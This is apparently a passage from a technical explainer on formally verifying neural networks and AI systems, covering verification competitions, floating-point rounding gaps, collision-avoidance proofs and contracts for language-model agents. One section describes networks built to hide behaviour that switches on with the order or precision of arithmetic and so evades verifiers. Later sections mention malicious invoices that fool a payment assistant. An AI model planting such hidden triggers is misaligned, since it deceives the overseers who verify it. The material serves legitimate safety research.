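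That total counts an instance as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. On safeNLP, the benchmark with boxes drawn around sentences and their paraphrases, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, but 647 of the answers were counterexamples. The classifier therefore failed its specification in 60% of the boxes, which a developer would need to know before using it to screen the assistant's email. Although its classifier is tiny, safeNLP also contributed over two-fifths of the winner's total.

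The taxiing benchmark gave a better result for its network. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. In 59 regions of positions and headings, the steering output therefore stays within the stated margin for every picture that the generator network can produce there. In the remaining region, the counterexample is an exact position, heading and picture for which the output exceeds the margin, which an engineer can investigate. The proofs do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because they do not cover how it moves after each steering command.

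The percentages also depend on how people chose the instances. For some image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed instances that basic bound propagation could already prove, so the tool's success rate on the remainder is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary pictures it could verify.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a larger contest, with 13 ranked tools, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%). This figure isn't comparable with its 95% in 2025, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and took in several that had been in a separate track.

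The 2026 results also give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A clean record is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and a false proof normally comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample.

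SoundnessBench, another of the benchmarks, addresses this by using networks with known but well-hidden counterexamples. In 2025, all 50 of its instances had a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found them all. NeuralSAT returned 12 proofs and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, returned 18, and both tools received points for them. If the benchmark is correct, all of these proofs must be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues say that such answers probably point to bugs in the verifier, which can occur even when the underlying algorithm is sound.

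### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the 2025 competition had from about 100 parameters (learned weights) to 138 million. The results do not get steadily worse with size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance in flight) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
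| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on the input region. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. VGG16, an image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input, but some of its specifications let only one pixel change. If a specification let every pixel change by a large amount, far more neurons in the same network would be undecided.

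Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGG16, yet the best verifier left 75 of 200 instances unresolved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark removed the easy instances and allowed only 100 seconds for each of the others. However, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, particularly the multiplication of quantities that both depend on the input. The transformers in the benchmark were also simplified, with two or three layers and an accuracy of only about 60%.

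Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons without changing its outputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks.

Methods have improved too. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances, with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

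Current language models are much larger than any network in the competition. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. No entrant has come close to verifying a transformer of that size by branch and bound, so the assistant's language model needs other methods.

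Another kind of proof takes less computation and works on larger networks. It uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which bounds how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Suppose the correct label scores 2 points above the next one, its lead over any other label changes by at most L = 5 points per unit of input change, and the specification allows the input to change by up to ε = 0.3. The lead can then shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points, so the label cannot change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that this check takes milliseconds per input and that recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters.

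But the check is incomplete. A single L has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the network's input space, so it usually overestimates the steepness near the input being checked. If the lead had been 1.4 points, the check would have failed without showing whether a counterexample exists. A successful check also proves only that small input changes don't alter the label, which is the substitute specification, with the weaknesses already described.

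### The proved network and the deployed network

Most of these proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every operation. Szász and colleagues give two examples of how rounding affects results. In double precision, with rounding downwards, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

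The order of operations may vary from run to run, because a graphics processor splits a long sum among many units working in parallel, and their partial results may arrive in a different order each time.

An attacker can use such a sum to switch a hidden behaviour on or off, because a neuron can output 0 on one computer and 1 on another. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of operations and behave differently in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. The proofs were correct for the real-number version of the network, which differs from the version that would run.

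Rounding caused problems in VNN-COMP 2025 even without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth in the check. Under the strict rule, a tool called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with 190 proofs for the 200 instances and no wrong answers. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and it came last. NNV's methods include one that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so the tolerance may have exposed false proofs as well as borderline cases.

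For 2026, the organisers stopped applying any tolerance to the inputs, because a looser input range changes the problem being solved. They also decided that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the specification exactly, on a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that violates it only within an output tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

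Murray tested how much rounding matters in practice, using a certifier that runs the Lipschitz check in exact arithmetic and that other researchers had formally verified. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that broke the certifier's guarantees, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the sizes people normally certify, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from the certified test images found no failures.

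Murray then altered the network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around a million are one-sixteenth apart, so rounding removes much of the fine detail in the signal. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, Murray found another picture within the certified distance that received a different label. After making the same change to a network that classifies colour photographs, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

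For most purposes, rounding alone is a small worry if the developer trained the network and trusts its weights, but it is a serious one for a firm that downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a proof that the network is harmless.

### Ways to narrow the gap

One response is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's own certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network to bound how much the outputs can change within the permitted distance. It then adds an allowance for the most that rounding could shift the outputs, both at the certified input and at every input within that distance. It approves an input only if the lead exceeds the sum of the bound and the allowance. The certifier rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted, and it rejected few correct ones except on the network for colour photographs. Measuring that network's rounding errors before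 deployment restored most of the correct certificates it had lost.

Murray verified the underlying theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof. The theory assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest available number, and it covers ReLU but not smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

PyRAT's developers likewise describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues doubt such claims where the order of operations can vary. They show that interval arithmetic bounds the exact result. Guaranteeing a bound on the deployed result is much harder, because it requires finding the orders of addition that make that result largest and smallest. They also mention the option of using fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

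A more literal approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this can catch. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), should never decrease as x grows, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would not hold for the real program.

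Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions like SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and supplying the code of the mathematical functions they lacked made little difference. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools within a year, so these results may soon be out of date, but the approach is far from ready for a camera network.

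The aircraft's engineers can first take the simpler step of fixing the processor, the software library and the order of operations, then running every test and replaying every counterexample on that exact setup. This does not make a real-number proof valid for the deployed network, but it lets them reproduce and measure how the deployed network differs from its real-number version. A firm that rents a language model over the internet usually controls no part of this setup.

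Errors in the verifier itself need a different remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare verdict of "proved" comes with nothing to check. A verifier could write out its cases and the inequalities that prove each one. For the property s ≤ 2, the cases would be a ≥ b and b ≥ a, with one line of algebra for each. A much smaller program could then confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that the algebra is right, and only that program would need to be trustworthy. These records could become very long for proofs with millions of cases. In both 2025 and 2026, the competition's organisers described mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal. The rounding problem would remain if the inequalities in the record concern real numbers.

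Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. During training, they compute bounds on its outputs over a small region around each example and penalise the network when those bounds permit a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN was then run on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

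| Pictures and permitted change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with proof | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

"Accuracy with proof" is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Raising the permitted change from 2 to 8 brightness steps lowers ordinary accuracy, which is measured on unaltered pictures, from 84% to 57%. A network that misreads about two pictures in five would be poorly suited to guiding an aircraft along a taxiway, even if many of its answers were proved.

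Widening the first network raised its accuracy by about two percentage points but lowered its accuracy with proof by almost six. The share of pictures without an answer rose by almost eight points, so the wide network may be just as robust as the standard one and only harder to verify.

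## Proving that the assembled system is safe

The neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft, became the standard subject for single-network proofs. Once a second, the system reads another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It then issues one of five advisories: carry on, turn weakly left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or turn strongly left or right at 3 degrees a second. The original design looked up each advisory in a very large table, which the developers later compressed by a factor of about a thousand into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

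*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports proofs about these networks for 177 regions of inputs. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. Another typical property requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But all such properties concern a single run of one network, so proving them doesn't show that the turn comes early enough or that the next second's advisory won't undo it.

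### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop of networks and aircraft avoids collisions. They chose assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system does not yet respond. The proof must show that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

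Most encounters end harmlessly, so a search that starts from every possible encounter wastes nearly all its effort. Bak and Tran started from the collisions:

1. They divided all collision states into cells by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the difference in altitude was changing. Cells 500 feet wide, with steps of 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, gave 1,267,200 cells.
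2. For each cell, they computed every state that would have led into it one second earlier under the last advisory. This calculation is exact, because the equations of motion are linear while the advisory stays the same.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones where a network really would have issued that advisory.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which shows that the system cannot reach the cell, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete path from a harmless start to a collision.

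The third step would need infinitely many runs, so they changed the system to round each state to its cell before running a network. A finite number of runs then covers every case, whatever the network's size or type. The method suits a system with five numerical inputs, but camera images would need far too many cells.

A path found this way belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original one. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened in the original system. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder had passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they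 are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A specification for the network alone would catch the fault only if someone had thought to require the same advisory at both ends.

Random simulation finds some of these collisions but misses the more extreme ones. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the altitude difference was changing, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain no collision. In 150 million simulations of this second kind, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

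Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a narrower range, in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so the original networks could still cause a collision in that range. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in half that time. Even the slowest speed in the range, about 680 miles an hour, is faster than an airliner cruises.

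The results apply to an early prototype and do not show whether any collision-avoidance system in service is safe. They also do not contradict the earlier proofs about single networks. Those proofs describe advisories, but a collision also depends on speed, turning rate, the order of advisories and when the system starts to respond. More proofs of the same kind would therefore not have shown that the system avoids collisions.

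### Following a closed loop forwards

Most verifiers for closed loops work forwards from a set of starting states to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from them. At each step, they bound the controller's output over the current set, using methods like those for a single network, and then bound where the physical system can move under any of those outputs. The result is the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

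The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is y metres from the centreline, and its controller corrects half of that distance at each step:

y′ = y + u, with u = −0.5y.

If the aircraft starts within one metre of the line, it is within half a metre after one step and within a millimetre after ten. Interval arithmetic gives much wider bounds because it treats y and u as unrelated. From y between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it computes that y′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step, so it exceeds a limit of three metres after three steps and reaches 58 metres after ten.

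The remedy is again to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. The verifier can then combine the two terms into y′ = 0.5y, which is exact. For a real network, it has to enclose the output between simple formulas, which adds a small error at each step. If that error is 0.01 metres and the loop halves every deviation, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.02 metres. If the loop does not shrink deviations, the same error adds up to 5 metres over 500 steps. A stable, strongly correcting controller is therefore easier to verify as well as safer.

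Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds, but ten pieces in each of four dimensions make 10,000 separate computations. Working backwards from the unsafe states can take much less computation when there are few of them. An earlier forward method took 227 processor-hours to analyse a simpler relative of ACAS Xu at one fixed pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's backward method took about a minute on 128 virtual processors to analyse the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds, though again for the rounded system.

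### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP event compares tools for this kind of problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach performed on twelve closed loops with neural-network controllers. CROWN-Reach builds on the single-network verifier α,β-CROWN. The organisers do not rank the tools.

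The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. They read the state of the physical system directly, so none of the benchmarks includes a camera. The benchmarks cover periods of 0.4 to 40 seconds.

| Benchmark | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, specially trained controller | 6 s | 30 | All four tools proved it |
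| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in a stated range. It does not show that the controller keeps a safe distance after those five seconds, or if the car ahead brakes again.

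For ten of the twelve benchmarks, at least one tool reached a verdict. The last two in the table remain unsolved as stated. For the pole on a cart, CORA had to shrink the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps, one every 0.02 seconds, make the bounds too loose. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, and the tools have difficulty handling this nonlinear limit.

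The size of the starting set also mattered in the quadrotor benchmark, which JuliaReach could not prove although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded with a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach covered the full set in 58 minutes by cutting it into 1,024 pieces, while CORA needed 33 seconds. A developer who tries only one tool may therefore blame the controller when a proof fails because of the tool.

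One of the ten verdicts, on VerticalCAS, rests on a simplification. VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend, and its specification must hold whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools instead set the acceleration by a fixed rule, using either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the second rule, three of the four initial climb rates led to a near collision, which is enough to refute the specification. The fourth did not, but that result doesn't cover every sequence of accelerations a pilot could choose.

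Small differences in the model can also change the result. Most tools assumed that the controller updates its command at fixed intervals, as the benchmarks require. immrax can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and on a simple pendulum it found a violation where the other three tools proved there was none. Both results can be correct because the tools analysed different systems. A team validating an aircraft therefore has to check that its proof assumes the same controller timing as the aircraft's computer uses.

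Results barely changed between 2025 and 2026, except that JuliaReach ran faster. Changing how controllers are trained offers more room for improvement. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, the organisers supplied an ordinary controller and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Replacing the camera network with an assumption

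The taxiing aircraft's camera network has far more inputs than any controller in ARCH-COMP, and nobody has an exact model of how light, paint and weather produce the camera's images. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with these problems by splitting the system in two and giving each part a contract, which requires its outputs to meet a guarantee whenever its inputs meet an assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2018 with a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The first contract is that the perception network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. The second is that the car stops within three seconds if the network outputs "red". Together they imply the property. Engineers can prove the second contract with established methods, but the first is difficult to prove because it must hold for every image of a red light.

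In a closed loop, the promises may depend on each other. For example, the aircraft stays near the line if the estimates are good, and the estimates are good if the aircraft stays near the line. The proof can avoid this circularity by using induction over time, so that each promise about one step relies only on promises about earlier steps.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts with the part of the system outside the network, which is easier to analyse, and computes how the network must behave for the whole system to be safe. The paper applies this method to TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

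Their simplest model has three positions (left, centre, right), three headings (left, straight, right) and three commands. With perfect estimates, the controller never causes a violation, so any danger comes from errors in perception. They let the estimates take any value and work backwards from the violations to find every estimate that makes a violation unavoidable. Forbidding exactly those estimates gives the weakest assumption that guarantees the modelled aircraft stays safe. Any network that doesn't meet it can cause a violation.

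Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and heading right, so only a left turn is safe. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller turn left: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network may therefore be wrong about the position or the heading, as long as the controller still turns left. If the aircraft is on the right but heading straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable, because going straight is also safe.

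This requirement is much closer to what matters than ordinary accuracy is. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that one version of the network places an aircraft on the left in the centre 68% of the time. When such an aircraft is also heading left, the network misreads the heading as straight only 4.3% of the time. The wrong position leads to a dangerous command only when the heading is wrong as well, which happens in 0.681 × 0.043, or about 2.9%, of cases.

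The size of the network doesn't affect this computation because the model doesn't include the network. The coarse model has 99 states, and a later version of the assumption, which refers only to the estimates, has seven. With 101 positions instead of three, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and computing the assumption takes 82 seconds on a laptop. More detailed physics would add states quickly, so modelling the aircraft's motion may become the bottleneck before the network does.

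A team must still show that the real camera and network meet the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider proving this infeasible. The team can instead test the network on pictures with known positions, or check its estimates while the aircraft taxis.

The check during taxiing uses the seven-state version because it has to work without the true position. The seven states are the combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor can calculate where the aircraft should be from its starting point and the command that each estimate will produce. This works only if every command has exactly the modelled effect. A crosswind or a worn tyre would make the calculated position drift from the real one, and the guarantee would no longer apply to the real aircraft.

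A computer check confirmed that the modelled system with the monitor never violates either limit. But when Păsăreanu and colleagues added error rates measured on 11,108 pictures, the probability that the network breaks the assumption at some point approached 1 as the journey grew longer. It rose more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network. If the network breaks the assumption, the monitor intervenes to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, but the guarantee is of little use to an airport if most long journeys end in an intervention.

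### Measured errors in bright and dark conditions

The weakest assumption shows which errors are dangerous, but not how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway if nothing stops it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They use labelled pictures to count how often the network gives each estimate for each true state of the aircraft. They then combine these frequencies with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and calculate the probability step by step.

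They did this separately for bright and dark pictures, because TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly 91.25% of the time in bright conditions but only 53.87% of the time in the dark. The table gives the highest probability of a violation during two periods of 20 steps each. The middle column is for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and the last column is for one with at least a 90% chance of starting at the far right.

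| Light in the two periods | Starting centred and straight | Starting at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

Pooling all the pictures gives 30.7%, which is ten times the figure for a bright journey and little more than half the figure for a dark one. The average may therefore not describe any single journey. The result again depends on the operating distribution, which suggests a practical restriction, since the aircraft could be fit for use only by day.

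These percentages are too high for any real aircraft, and Watson and colleagues advise treating them cautiously because the models are simplified. The comparison between rows is more informative than any one figure. But another simplification could make the results too optimistic. Given the light and the aircraft's state, the model draws each error independently of the last, so it can understate the risk from a shadow that causes the same error in picture after picture. To detect such repeated errors, a team would need recordings of whole journeys, because separate pictures don't show how long errors last.

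Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for journeys of any length. Suppose that every period starting from some set of conditions has at most a probability ε of failure, and that if it does not fail, it ends in the same set of conditions. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Without the second requirement, one period could end with the aircraft near the edge, and the next would begin from a more dangerous position than the calculation allowed for. In bright light, they could prove the rule's premises with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten periods and 63% for a hundred. If bright and dark periods may follow each other in any order, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound for ten periods exceeds 97%.

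The same rule gives a much better result when ε is zero. The paper's second example is a small racing car that estimates its position with a laser scanner. On straight sections of track, the modelled car never fails from a broad set of starting positions, so the bound stays at zero for any number of these sections. A proof that covers every case can extend over an unlimited time because it leaves no failure probability, however small, to accumulate.

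### Adding failures across components and steps

The same arithmetic applies to any system whose components have probabilistic contracts. Suppose that at each step the aircraft's controller breaks its contract with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the steering gear with at most 2 in 10,000 and the camera network with at most 5 in 10,000. If the system is safe whenever all three contracts hold, its failure probability per step is at most

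0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.0008,

or 8 in 10,000.

This sum does not assume that the components fail independently. If two components fail together, it counts the event twice, so the sum can only be too high. If the three bounds are exact, the true figure lies between 5 in 10,000, when the rarer failures happen only when the camera also fails, and 8 in 10,000, when no two failures coincide. Assuming independence would barely lower the upper figure, to 7.998 in 10,000.

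Bounds add up across steps in the same way, and there are usually many more steps than components. The bound of 8 in 10,000 per step becomes 80% over 1,000 steps and reaches 100%, which is uninformative, after 1,250.

A success rate that sounds high can therefore be poor. If the assistant that handles email and payments succeeds at 99.9% of its steps, independently, it completes a task of 1,000 steps with probability

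0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To raise this to 99%, it could fail at most about once in 100,000 steps.

Dependence between steps matters far more than dependence between components. If an average of 0.1% of steps fail, the share of 1,000-step tasks the assistant completes can range from none to 99.9%. It completes none if every task contains exactly one failure, and 99.9% if all the failures fall in one task out of a thousand, perhaps because that task involves a file the assistant cannot read. The success rate per step is the same in both cases, so a team should also measure how often whole tasks succeed.

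The bounds also have to hold in the states the system reaches. If engineers measured the steering gear's failure rate of 2 in 10,000 on dry ground, they cannot use it in the sum for a wet taxiway. A failure rate averaged over all test pictures may not hold either, because the aircraft may spend most of its time in the states where the network performs worst.

### Contracts for language-model agents

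Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose to apply such contracts to agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. The paper is a position paper, and its numerical example uses illustrative estimates. It divides the checks into three layers:

- The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules that apply, before the agent observes the world.
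- The operational layer checks whether the present situation lies within the stated operating conditions and decides how much freedom the agent may have.
- The functional layer checks each action while the agent carries it out.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a care-home robot receives instructions to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours, the operational layer blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and the functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For probabilities of 0.9999, 0.9998 and 0.9995, this lower bound is 0.9992, which equals 1 minus the sum of the layers' failure probabilities.

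Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guardrail can replace the three layers, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, a filter that checks only the user's request has no information about who will be in the corridor. This is a convincing argument against checking only the request or the plan, but a weaker one for having exactly three separate components, since one program could run throughout the task and check everything as the information arrives. They reply that such a program would implicitly contain the three stages, so their claim is mostly about the order of the checks.

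The design only partly fits the email and payment assistant. The first layer could check that a plan matches the user's request, and the second could check that the user has not revoked access and that only one copy is running. For the third, the paper relies largely on control theory, which uses equations of motion to keep a machine within safe limits. An assistant has no comparable equations. The third layer can enforce the £5,000 cap by keeping a running total of payments, but nothing similar exists for the wording of an email.

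The proposal also depends on several assumptions that remain unmet, the most basic being that a team can estimate the probabilities. Each step in an agent's trace depends on the earlier ones, so the usual formulas for independent trials do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but nobody has yet extended them to layered agents whose tasks vary in length. Each estimate also has a margin of error, and combining the layers makes the overall margin wider. When a provider updates the language model, the team has to estimate all the probabilities again.

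Layers that share a language model may also fail together. Summing their failure probabilities is still valid, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that the result becomes too pessimistic. This holds only when the system needs every layer to work. If a second layer is meant to catch the first layer's mistakes, shared failures make the system less safe than independent failures would.

Contracts are also brittle, because an ordinary contract guarantees nothing if an assumption is even slightly wrong. Bensalem and colleagues want a small breach to weaken the guarantee only a little, which requires a way to measure the breach. For an aircraft's position, the breach can be measured as a distance. There is no accepted measure for a plan written in words, and two payment instructions that differ by one digit may send the money to different people.

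The proposal covers a single agent that answers to one person. If the assistant also exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, no layer checks whether those messages are true or who authorized them. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified person, but they treat its design as an open problem.

They say little about deliberate attacks, which are harder to account for in this calculation than accidents. A failure probability describes situations that arise with a stable frequency. A thief who finds an invoice that gets past the first layer can send it again the next day, and to every other firm that uses the same assistant. The failure rate measured on last year's invoices then no longer predicts how often the system will fail in use.

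## Proving the ordinary software around the model

Even when a thief's invoice fools the assistant's language model, the payment has to go through ordinary software. If that software enforces a cap of £5,000 a day per recipient, the cap holds however often the thief fools the model. A proof of the cap can treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests, so it needs no assumption about how the model behaves.

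This makes the conventional parts of a combined AI system the best place to start with proof. They include access control, which decides who may do what; policy engines, which apply written rules to each request; isolation, which keeps one program away from another's data; and tool interfaces, which turn a model's requests into actions. These parts are small compared with a language model, and people can specify exactly what they should do, which is not possible for a task such as recognising a pedestrian. Mondl and colleagues add that an attacker cannot use persuasion to bypass a deterministic policy engine's rules.

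The proof is of little use if payments can bypass the check. If the model can also control a browser that is logged in to the bank, it can pay anyone any amount. So the payment program must hold the only copy of the bank password, and the operating system must stop the model's other tools from reading it.

### How a machine-checked proof works

A machine-checked proof shows that code meets a specification, written in logic, for every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The guarantee still depends on the checker, the specification and any description of the programming language or hardware that the proof relies on. Engineers call the components that a guarantee depends on without proof the trusted base.

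Program specifications often take the form of a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. In interactive provers such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the user writes out the proof. In Dafny and Verus, the user adds hints to the program and an automatic solver fills in most of the steps.

For the transfer cap, the program computes the 24-hour total paid(r) from its own log of transfers. The program handles one request at a time:

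```
pay(r, a):
    if a > 0 and paid(r) + a ≤ 5000:
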